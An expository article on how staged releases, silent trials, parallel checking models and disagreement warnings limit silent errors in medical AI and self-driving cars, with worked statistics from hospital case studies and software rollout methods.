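# Staged Release and Model-Disagreement Warnings as Safeguards for High-Stakes Machine Learning

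## Silent errors and the three safeguards against them

In machine learning, a silent error is a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. Silent errors do the most harm where people act on a model's output and cannot easily undo the consequences, as in medicine and driving. Three safeguards can limit that harm: releasing a new model in stages, running other models on the same inputs, and warning a person (or stopping the system) when the models disagree.

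A typical silent error occurred at a hospital in Esbjerg, Denmark, in the summer of 2021. The emergency department's head CT scans went automatically to RAPID ICH, a commercial program that looks for bleeding inside the skull. If the program finds signs of a bleed, it sends the relevant images back to the hospital's archive under the label "suspected hemorrhage"; otherwise it sends nothing. One patient had fresh bleeding in the space around the brain, and the program sent nothing, as it does for a healthy brain. Two senior neuroradiologists on the research team later re-read all 844 usable scans from those three months, and *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) reports eight such misses.

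Programs of this kind also fail in ways that staff can see. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* that another bleeding detector returned an error instead of an answer on 3,383 of 61,704 scans (5.5%) at the US Veterans Affairs teleradiology service, whose radiologists read scans from distant hospitals. Staff can plan for these errors because the scan has no result and someone reads it as before, whereas a silent miss gives nobody a reason to act.

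The harm from a missed bleed depends on who else looks at the scan. The US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2025), cleared a similar program, Scaida BrainCT-ICH, only for alerting radiologists to suspicious scans so that they can read those first. A radiologist still reads the unflagged scans in their usual order, so a patient whose bleed is missed loses the chance of an earlier reading. The harm is greater if the radiologist takes the missing flag as reassurance. Many missed bleeds are small. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), one of the 11 misses was in an 83-year-old who came in after a minor fall, spent four days under observation and went home without any intervention. But in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021) ran a program from the company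 Aidoc on 4,946 scans from a Berlin trauma center and 17 hospitals in its network. Just over half of the 33 bleeds it missed measured 5 millimeters or more, and the largest measured 18 millimeters.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

The maker of RAPID ICH did test it. The US clearance for version 1.0, which Esbjerg used, gives a sensitivity of 89.9% (the share of real bleeds flagged) and a specificity of 94.3% (the share of bleed-free scans not flagged). Sensitivity at Esbjerg was similar, at 87.3%, though that figure rests on only 63 bleeds. Specificity was much lower, at 74%. The program raised 203 false alarms on Esbjerg's 781 bleed-free scans, while the clearance figure implies about 45.

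The mix of patients probably explains part of this. Thickened membranes around the brain accounted for 71 of the false alarms, and calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, a structure inside the brain, for another 58. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median age at Esbjerg was 67. Test sets often contain more bleeds and fewer of these common lookalikes. In one earlier study of the same version, 52% of the scans showed bleeding, against 7.5% at Esbjerg. The FDA cleared Scaida on 294 past scans, 63.9% of them with bleeding, and without clinical tests. That left about 106 bleed-free scans to test for false alarms, roughly as many as Esbjerg's emergency department produces in two weeks. A later version of RAPID ICH did far better (96.2% and 99.5%) on a sample in which 10.7% of scans showed bleeding, so Esbjerg's figures don't show how well the current product performs. Still,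 the hospital could not have predicted its own false-alarm rate from the clearance document.

Once a model is in use, the correct answers arrive late or never. Esbjerg's scans date from 2021, but the error counts came out in January 2026, when the maker was already on version 3.0. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiology software is usually monitored by having radiologists label small samples by hand, after the fact. Hospitals also rely on informal feedback and incident reports, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) criticizes as inconsistent and prone to missing problems as they emerge. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the same Stanford group, states that most radiology AI now in use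 lacks robust monitoring of any kind.

Even fewer correct answers are available if no person reads the scan. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers that arrangement for the United Kingdom. Hospitals normally audit discrepancies between a first report and a later reading, but those audits stop without a radiologist in the process. The article suggests that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the X-rays the software has classified as normal.

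A program's errors can also affect more patients than one radiologist's, because the program has the same weaknesses at every hospital that runs it. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined a single bleeding detector at a British teleradiology company that takes scans from 44 hospitals. In the Berlin network, 16 of the program's 33 misses were directly under the skull bone. This hints at a common blind spot, although Kundisch and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a bleed's location and the chance of a miss.

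### The three safeguards

Staged release means using a new model for a small share of cases, users or conditions first, and widening its use only after checks. It often follows a silent trial, or shadow mode, where the model runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. If a check goes badly, the operator returns to the earlier model or way of working, which is called a rollback. Staged release limits how many people a bad model can affect. Had Esbjerg started with a tenth of its scans, the program would have raised about 20 false alarms in three months where the clearance figure implied four or five, and someone would surely have noticed. Missed bleeds would have been harder to detect. A tenth of the scans would have included about six bleeds and, on average, less than one miss, so the trial could easily have recorded no misses, even though they are the most serious error.

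Running models in parallel means giving the same input to more than one model. People act on the output of the primary model and use the output of a checking model only for comparison. Several models that perform the same task on the same input form an ensemble. Fang and colleagues built an ensemble of five models to check a commercial bleeding detector, which gives a yes or a no for each scan and picks out the suspicious images. The detector's maker does not disclose its design or training data, but the comparison requires only the models' outputs, which is a large practical advantage for a hospital that buys its software.

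Parallel models let people notice an error only if the models fail on different cases. A shared error is a case on which both models give the same wrong output, so no warning follows. In the Stanford data, the detector and all five checking models were wrong together on 138 of 2,919 scans. Error correlation measures how much more or less often two models err on the same case than chance would predict, on a scale from -1 to 1. The Berlin study gives an idea of how much a second reader with different weaknesses can add, though it paired a program with a radiologist. The radiologists' reports contained 33 bleeds that the program had missed, and the program flagged 29 that the reports had missed. Nobody knows how many bleeds both missed, because the neuroradiologists re-read only the scans on which the program and the report disagreed.

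Two models disagree when their outputs on the same input differ by more than a set threshold. A disagreement warning alerts a person or stops the system while there is still time to change the outcome, instead of only recording the disagreement in a log. *Advanced machine learning in action* (2018) reports that nearly half of deaths from bleeding in the skull occur within the first 24 hours, and in a moving car there may be only seconds to act. The person who receives the warning must also be able to do something useful. Hospitals are comparatively well suited to warnings because a radiologist can open the scan again.

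### Threshold, precision, recall and base rate

Esbjerg's three months contain all the numbers one needs to judge an alarm.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program marked the scan | 55 | 203 | 258 |
| Program left it unmarked | 8 | 578 | 586 |
| Total | 63 | 781 | 844 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real events that an alarm catches, here 55 of 63 bleeds, or 87.3%. Precision is the share of alarms that are for real events, here 55 of 258, or 21.3%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real events, here 63 of 844, or 7.5%. A detection model typically computes a score for each case and flags the case when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but also flags more healthy brains, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

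Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the model:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free cases that the alarm flags, which was 26% at Esbjerg. Base rates can differ widely even within one institution. At Stanford, Fang and colleagues found bleeding on 6.5% of emergency scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, Esbjerg's program would reach a precision of 64% on those inpatient scans, three times its precision in the Danish emergency department. Precision on a test set likewise falls when the program is used where the base rate is lower. Scaida's published figures imply a precision of 93% on its test scans and 38% at Esbjerg's base rate.

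A change in the base rate is one form of distribution shift, in which the cases a model is used on differ from those in its training data. Other forms come from new scanners, new imaging protocols and different patients. These can also change recall and the false-alarm rate, and the formula then gives a wrong answer if the old values are used. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) warns that hospitals without regular audits may keep using a model through "silent performance degradation", and recommends that they set rules in advance for when to stop using it.

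A disagreement warning is meant to catch the primary model's errors, so its recall is the share of those errors it flags, and its precision is the share of warnings that point to a real error. These errors can be rare. Esbjerg's program left 586 scans unmarked, and only 8 of them (1.4%) contained a bleed. Antulov and colleagues also had a first-year radiology resident read all the scans. The resident found 95.2% of the bleeds and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the scans without one. Suppose a checking model had matched the resident's accuracy and its errors were independent of the program's. On the unmarked scans, it would have disagreed with the program about seven or eight of the missed bleeds and about 53 scans with no bleed. Recall would be about 95%, but only one warning in eight would point to a real miss.

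That comes to fewer than five warnings a week, which is probably acceptable for catching seven or eight bleeds. But the supposition is optimistic, because most of the bleeds that the program missed were small, and a second model might well have trouble with the same ones.

With several checking models, the threshold can be the number that disagree. Fang and colleagues marked a "bleed" output as doubtful when at least three of the five checking models disagreed, and a "no bleed" output only when all five did.

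### Two clocks, three clocks and N-version programming

Engineers relied on redundancy long before machine learning. An old sailors' rule was to take one chronometer to sea, or three, but never two, because when two clocks differ, the navigator knows that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which. Engineers call the two-unit arrangement dual modular redundancy; it can detect a fault but not correct it. A hospital with one primary model and one checking model has the same limitation, so the radiologist has to provide a third judgment when the models disagree.

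In triple modular redundancy, three units do the same work and a majority vote overrules a single faulty one. If each unit is right with probability *p*, the units fail independently, and the vote itself never fails, then the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 90%, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

Voting among identical units protects against faults that affect one unit at a time, such as a burnt-out component, but not against software mistakes, because every copy of the program produces the same wrong output. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Teams that have no contact with each other write the same program from one specification, using different algorithms and programming languages. The finished versions run side by side, and another program compares their outputs at agreed points and chooses a result,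 such as the one most versions share.

Chen and Avizienis conjectured that having separate teams write versions of the same program would make identical faults much rarer. An error in the common specification would still reach every version, and even with a sound specification, the approach depends on different teams making different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently and rejected that assumption. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that using diverse versions improves reliability over a single version, but no agreement on how much.

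## Running a new model silently before anyone relies on it

In a silent trial, developers run the new model, hide its outputs from users, and later check them against what happened. This requires only the new model, whereas N-version programming requires several programs. If the Esbjerg hospital had begun with a silent trial, it would have learned of the 203 false alarms without showing any of them to a radiologist.

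*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternative names for this practice. The University of Adelaide's page on *Project CANAIRI*, an international effort to set standards for these trials, defines the practice by two conditions: the tool runs on live or near-live data, and its predictions don't yet affect patient care or the hospital's operations. Other common tests meet only one of these conditions.

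| | Cases | Who acts on the output | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Past cases with known outcomes | Nobody | Accuracy on stored data |
| Silent trial | Live cases | Nobody | Accuracy on live data |
| Limited live release | A small share of live cases | Staff or users | Accuracy and effects in use |
| A/B test | Live cases split at random between two versions | Staff or users | Difference in results between the versions |

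Software companies often run a silent trial just before a limited release. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintain machine-learning models in working products. Ten of them described releasing new models in stages. One engineer in cybersecurity ran new versions silently beside the current model to see what difference they would make. A manager in advertising used silent runs to discard ideas that would have failed later.

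### From live data to a decision

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail how Stanford's hospital system silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal. The eventual aim was to discourage doctors from ordering tests with predictable results.

Engineers must first connect the model to live data. The Stanford team trained its models on a research copy of the hospital's records, but a live model has to use the record system's own database, where the same information may have a different name or format. Engineers must match every item between the two, and it is easy to make mistakes. Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues (2023) found 14 different names related to creatinine, a common blood measurement, at Duke University's hospitals (*Accelerating health system innovation*). If engineers miss one of these names, the model receives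 no value for patients whose results are stored under it.

At Stanford, the model ran whenever a doctor signed an order for the relevant test. The record system sent the patient's identifier to the software, which fetched the patient's data and computed a prediction. During the silent trial, the software saved the prediction only to a database, along with the time and the input data, instead of showing it on the doctor's screen as it would in normal use. Saving the inputs lets engineers check later whether a wrong prediction came from the model or from faulty data.

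The team then waits for outcomes. A scheduled program can look up each test result and pair it with the stored prediction. Laboratory results arrive quickly, but if the model predicts readmission within 30 days, the team must wait at least 30 days for each patient's outcome.

Finally, the team compares predictions with outcomes and decides whether to release the model, repair it and run another trial, or drop it. At Duke, a few clinical leaders also review delayed results during the silent period to check whether the proposed thresholds make sense. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision on results from the silent trial rather than the retrospective ones. Their trial lasted five weeks and cost less than $300 in cloud computing, although the staff who build and maintain such a system cost far more.

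### The kidney model that failed in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that did well on past records but was useless on live ones. The model was meant to predict from an ultrasound whether a child with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly, would eventually need surgery. In some infants the swelling goes away by itself, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also undergo painful tests that involve radiation.

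The team had 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 children and tested the model on a random fifth of them. It reached an AUC of 0.90. AUC stands for "area under the curve", but there is an easier way to understand it. Pick one obstructed kidney and one unobstructed kidney at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the obstructed one the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(obstructed score > unobstructed score) + ½ × P(scores equal)

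A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so it doesn't change with the threshold. It also doesn't change with the base rate if the scores within each group stay the same.

The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated their patients as usual, while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for 523 examinations of 150 children. The AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The model was probably giving nearly every kidney the same score, because the AUC's uncertainty range was 0.50 to 0.50 and random scores would have produced a wider range.

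The team suspected three causes. The children were younger than those in the training data, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The new images also looked different because they were PNG files, which keep all the detail, while the training images were JPEG files, which discard some to save space. The team then tried the repairs one after another.

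| Model and test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, past records | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, first silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Images re-saved as JPEG, first silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| JPEG images plus age and side, first silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Same, retrained, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

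The file format accounts for nearly the whole failure, although Kwong and colleagues list all three causes in their summary. Re-saving the images raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.84 on its own. Adding age and side contributed about 0.01, with or without the format change, and in the second silent trial a version that used only the images did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.92. Splitting the original records differently would not have revealed the problem, because they all had the same format.

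The team had used the same 523 examinations to find the repair, so the 0.85 is not a fully independent result. The 0.91 is better evidence because the team tested the model on 711 new examinations from 202 children, after retraining it on the old data plus the first silent trial. But the sensitivity of 97% is based on 75 obstructed examinations of only 28 children. Kwong and colleagues treated repeat examinations of the same child as independent, so their uncertainty range of 93% to 100% is probably too narrow. "Obstructed" here means that the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes.

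### Smaller declines at Stanford and Great Ormond Street

Toronto's collapse was extreme, but smaller declines seem to be common. All 12 Stanford models had a lower AUC in the silent trial than on past records. The drops ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaged just under 0.05. Corbin and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including changes in the patients, data missing at the time of prediction, and imperfect matching between the two databases. Unlike the Toronto team, they didn't fix these problems one by one, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

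*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, to predict whether a heart patient will stay for up to three days or for longer. The model was right for 88% of the 302 past cases in the test set. From January to June 2024 it ran silently on 1,052 admissions and was right for 77.6%. Averaged over short and long stays, precision was 76.8% and sensitivity 76.1%.

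The error rate rose from 12% on the test set to 22% in the silent run, so Rigny and colleagues seem generous in calling the results consistent. Part of the rise comes from a different mix of patients. Long stays, which the model predicts more reliably, made up 73% of the test set, but the published figures imply that they made up only about 61% of the silent run. This change alone would have raised the error rate to only about 14%. The model also did worse within each group, identifying 82% of long stays, down from 91%, and 70% of short stays, down from 79%. A hospital might still find the model useful for planning its beds, but it would want to decide before the trial how large a decline it would accept.

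Performance does not always decline during a silent run. Schinkel and colleagues (2023) monitored a model in real time while withholding its outputs from clinicians. Its performance stayed stable although clinical conditions changed, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026).

### What a silent trial can find

A broken data feed is perhaps the most useful problem to find, because it can ruin a good model and is often easy to fix. At Stanford, models did better when more of the patient's data was available at prediction time. Corbin and colleagues therefore suggest that a model could withhold its prediction when too much data is missing.

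A silent trial can also expose a badly chosen group of test patients. Suppose researchers test a model on past records of people with a confirmed disease and people who turned out to be healthy, leaving out everyone whose diagnosis remained unclear. The live model has to handle the unclear cases too, because nobody knows on the day of admission who belongs in which group.

A single piece of information can cause the same problem. The past records at Great Ormond Street didn't show when staff had entered each diagnosis code, so Rigny and colleagues assumed the initial codes were available on the first day. This is plausible for a specialist hospital whose patients usually arrive with a diagnosis. But if staff added some codes later, the retrospective test gave the model information it lacked in the silent run, which might explain part of the decline.

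A silent trial can reveal drift, or gradual distribution shift, if it is recent and lasts long enough. Stanford's past records ended in 2021 and its silent trial took place in early 2023, so the trial data reflected any changes in between. But the trial lasted only five weeks in winter, so it couldn't reveal seasonal changes, and no silent trial can rule out drift that begins after it ends.

Duke estimates the number of alerts per shift from past records before the silent period begins. Toronto's figures show why it is worth counting them again on live data. The test on past records implied that the model would flag 31% of unobstructed kidneys, but it flagged all of them in the first silent trial and 46% in the second. The second trial produced roughly 293 false alarms and 73 correct ones, a precision of 20%, even though the AUC had fully recovered to 0.91. A clinic that looked only at the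 AUC would not have expected so many false alarms.

Silent trials can also check for differences between groups of patients. In Toronto, sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that included obstructed kidneys. Specificity varied more. It was 48% for children with swelling on the left side and 60% for those with swelling on the right.

### Uneven practice

The three hospitals' results are hard to compare because they reported different sets of measures. Toronto gave AUC, sensitivity and specificity, Stanford's main results were AUCs, and Great Ormond Street gave accuracy, precision and sensitivity. Such differences appear to be typical. El Arab and colleagues summarize a 2026 review of silent trials in medicine by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found large differences in what researchers call these trials and how they report them, and no formal guidance on how to run one. In their own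 review of how clinical AI performs after development, El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and included 18 studies. They name only four that involved silent trials, shadow mode or another kind of staged introduction.

The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* presents the Tikhomirov review as part of the CANAIRI project, which intends to write such guidance. The project also aims to extend silent trials beyond accuracy to costs, legal questions and how a tool fits into people's work.

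Published trials may not be representative either. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project and previously worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard". If teams seldom write papers about the models they abandon after a silent trial, the published results look more encouraging than the full set would.

### What silence hides

A silent trial can't show how people will react to a model's outputs, because nobody sees them. El Arab and colleagues describe a study of brain scans in which help from a language model improved diagnostic performance on average but also led people to change some decisions wrongly. A silent trial would have measured the model's own accuracy but missed both of these effects.

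People may also ignore an accurate model. Duke built a tool to identify low-risk heart attack patients in the emergency department who didn't need intensive care. Emergency physicians overwhelmingly ignored it. They had to enter data by hand, the benefit went mostly to the intensive care unit, and they told the developers that they didn't need a "tool to tell them how to do their job". Interviews during a silent trial might catch some of these problems early. The Toronto team found that a prediction took less than a minute to produce. It also surveyed 44 patients and families, of whom 68% supported using AI in their care, but their approval is weak evidence of whether busy doctors will use a model.

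The other large gap arises when a model's outputs change the data collected afterward. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the treatment prevents half of those cases. Only 20 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the model's measured precision falls from 40% to 20% although the model hasn't changed. A silent trial avoids this distortion because nobody acts on the flags, so its figures are cleaner than most the hospital can collect later. After release, Stanford's system can withhold outputs from a random share of cases, which lets engineers estimate the undistorted performance.

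Silent testing is harder in driving because each action affects what the cameras record next. A silent steering model receives images from a car that someone else is steering. If the model would have turned slightly too far left, the car stays in its lane anyway, and the next image doesn't reflect the error. Small errors therefore don't add up as they would if the model were steering.

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person is offered, have a similar problem. Shankar and colleagues conclude that engineers can't evaluate these systems in shadow mode at all, because users never interact with the new model's recommendations. To learn whether people would click on a new recommendation, a company has to show it to some of them.

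## Deciding how fast to widen a release

A silent trial exposes nobody to the new model's mistakes, but a live release does, so the operator has to decide how many people to include at each stage. A simple sum gives the number harmed before the operator stops a bad release:

people harmed = cases per day × share exposed × harm rate × days until detection

Suppose a service handles 1 million cases a day, a new model harms 1 person in 1,000, and the operator needs two days to notice and roll back. The model harms 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 2 = 20 people at 1% exposure and 2,000 at full exposure. Because the old model makes mistakes too, the harm rate in this calculation should be the extra harm the new model causes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly multiplies queries by failure rate to estimate how many unsafe answers a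 language model will give in use.

The calculation treats the two-day delay as fixed, which is right if slow reports or slow decisions cause it. Sometimes, though, the delay comes from waiting for enough evidence. Suppose the old model harms 1 person in 1,000 and the new one harms 2 in 1,000. At 1% exposure, with an equally large comparison group on the old model, two days produce about 40 harmed people in the new group and 20 in the old, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. At 0.1% exposure, it takes 20 days to reach the same numbers. The smaller stage harms just as many extra people but takes ten times as long, so below some size, shrinking a stage further adds delay without reducing harm.

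The longer harm takes to appear, the more people are harmed before anyone can respond. If it appears only after 30 days, the 1% stage in the first example will have harmed 300 people by the time the first reports arrive. A rollback also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that restoring an agent's earlier configuration can't undo irreversible actions it has taken outside the system.

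### What a clean stage proves

Suppose a stage ends without a single failure. If the model fails at rate *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version of the 3/*n* bound for small medical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use 3/*n* for side effects that no trial participant had. After 250 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%, so a model that fails in 1% of cases could still have produced that record.

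The table applies the bound to the service with 1 million cases a day.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time needed at 1% exposure | People harmed per day at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 days | 1 |

Few hospitals have close to this volume. At Esbjerg's rate of 844 usable scans in three months, 30,000 cases would take almost nine years. A small first stage can therefore catch common failures but provides almost no evidence about rare, severe ones, so a clean record in that stage is a poor reason to widen the release.

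The bound also holds only if someone would have noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If staff notice only half of all failures, 250 cases with no reported failures rule out only rates above 2.4%. The bound for a subgroup depends on the subgroup's size. If 10,000 cases without a failure include 100 infants, the bound is 0.03% overall but 3% for infants.

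Recording the type of each failure also matters. A safety monitor in a car can brake needlessly or miss a real hazard, and a log that labels both only as "failure" doesn't distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show mathematically that such coarse records can lead analysts to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the records cautiously.

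Ruling out a high failure rate is easier than showing that a new model is better than an old one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a series of tests with no harmful results should change our estimate of a model's harm rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 such tests lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 43%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same number of tests lowers it to about 7%.

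One way around these limits is to record how close the model came to failing, not just whether it failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. For each test question, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model never gives one. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions about making dangerous substances to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for a warning but rather imprecise for a release decision. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of forecasts were too low, and the method assumes that later questions resemble the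 test questions.

### Growing a fleet of cars

Self-driving cars are an extreme case. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem in which developers want to be confident that the cars are safe enough before driving them at scale, but only driving at scale can provide that confidence. US drivers cause an average of about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an earlier calculation that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. The 3/*n* bound gives a similar figure.

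Bishop and colleagues ask the more modest question of how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap becomes too high. Suppose engineers are 80% confident, from simulations and test tracks, that a car has practically no dangerous faults, and they want a 90% chance of no mishap in the next period. The fleet can then drive about three times as far as it has already driven safely. One car can drive for the first month, three cars for the second, and nine for the third. After those three months without a mishap, the fleet has driven 13 car-months and can drive another 39, which would take nine cars 4.3 months.

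The calculation makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 20%. A very dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and a nearly safe one would probably not crash soon. The worst case is a car between the two, with about a 61% chance of surviving the driving so far and a 23% chance of surviving three times that much additional driving. The clean record lowers the probability that the car is faulty from 20% to about 13%. Multiplying this by the 77% chance that such a car crashes during the additional driving gives the 10% risk.

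Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the engineers' initial 80%, and the road record adds only a little. The argument also fails after a single mishap. It holds only if the car and its use stay the same, but developers update their cars often, and a few test cars can't cover every region and season. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend this version only for the early test period of cars meant for public roads.

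### A budget for harm

When some harm is tolerable and easy to measure, an operator can set a limit on it in advance. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents such a method for software companies, built using data from LinkedIn. The operator chooses a harm budget *B*, the total harm the release may cause, and a tolerance *δ*, the acceptable probability of "ruin", which means exceeding that budget.

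The method measures harm by comparing each exposed user's outcome under the new version with what it would have been under the old one, then adding up the differences. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, so the method estimates the missing one from a randomly chosen control group that stays on the old version.

The next step is to split the tolerance across the stages. If each of *T* stages has a probability *Δ* of exhausting the budget, the release gets through all of them with probability (1 − *Δ*)ᵀ. Setting this equal to 1 − *δ* gives

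*Δ* = 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*T*)

With a tolerance of 5% and five stages, *Δ* is 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.02% per stage. The operator can also split the tolerance unevenly or reserve part of it for later stages.

After each stage, the method combines the new data with the operator's prior beliefs to update its estimate of the average outcome under each version. Each updated estimate, or posterior, is a bell curve centered on the best guess, with a standard deviation that shrinks as data accumulate. The estimated harm so far is the difference between the two averages multiplied by the number of users exposed.

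The method then picks the largest next stage that satisfies

expected total harm + 2.32 × standard deviation of total harm ≤ *B*

Both terms include the harm the next stage might cause. The 2.32 comes from the bell curve, where a value has a 1.02% chance of being more than 2.32 standard deviations above the average. The next stage can include at most half of the users, and the release stops if no stage is small enough to satisfy the condition.

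For example, with a budget of 500 units of harm, 500 new users per stage, and the noise level and vague prior beliefs that Li and colleagues use in their simulations, the first stage may include only 15 users, because the new version could be terrible. If the estimated average harm among those 15 is zero, the second stage may include 245 users. If it is 1 unit per user, the second stage may include 156. At 5 units it may include only 57, and at 30 the release stops.

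Li and colleagues simulated ten-stage releases, running each scenario 5,000 times and allowing a 5% chance of exceeding the budget for harm. In four scenarios with differently distributed outcomes, releases exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time. In a fifth, the new version became steadily worse from one stage to the next, and the method failed to keep the risk within 5%. It predicts each stage from earlier ones, so it always underestimated the coming harm. This is a serious weakness for machine-learning models, because distribution shift can make them steadily worse in the same way.

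They also compared their method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, whose staff had chosen the stage sizes without a formal budget. LinkedIn's schedule roughly matched one that the method produces with a 1% tolerance and part of the budget held back. But LinkedIn could share only group averages, so the individual outcomes in this comparison were simulated.

The method assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Radiology software can easily violate this assumption. If a bleeding detector raises a false alarm and moves one patient to the front of the queue, other patients wait longer, including some in the control group. Comparing the two groups misses some of this harm because the delay affects both. The method also needs the outcomes of one stage to set the size of the next, which is a problem when outcomes take months to arrive.

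Another problem is that the budget counts net harm, so a model that slightly helps a thousand patients and badly injures one may appear to have used none of it. A separate budget for severe injuries would be safer in medicine, but by the 3/*n* bound, a small stage provides little information about how often such injuries occur.

Many companies use a much cruder rule and launch if they find no statistically significant harm. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, criticize this because the less data a team collects, the easier it is to pass. They propose a limit on expected loss, an idea they take from drug trials that raise the dose step by step:

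expected loss = *s* × φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*/*s*)

Here *m* is the estimated effect (positive if the change helps), *s* is its standard error, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. If the estimated effect is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 × *s*. A test with a standard error of 0.5% therefore gives an expected loss of 0.2%, and one with a standard error of 5% gives 2%. The usual rule allows both launches. Meta's rule blocks any launch with an expected loss above 1%, so it blocks only the second.

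The rule matched all 17 past decisions that Alcain and colleagues examined, in which experts had approved 14 launches and blocked three. This is weak support because the researchers had chosen the 1% limit to fit those decisions. When they left out each decision in turn and set the limit from the rest, the rule missed one of the three blocked launches.

Most of this work concerns ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that staged releases of machine-learning models under changing data have received little formal study. Random assignment helps because the same changes in the data affect the old and new models at the same time. But if engineers retrained the new model on faulty recent data, it may have a problem that the old one lacks.

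### Looking at the data every day

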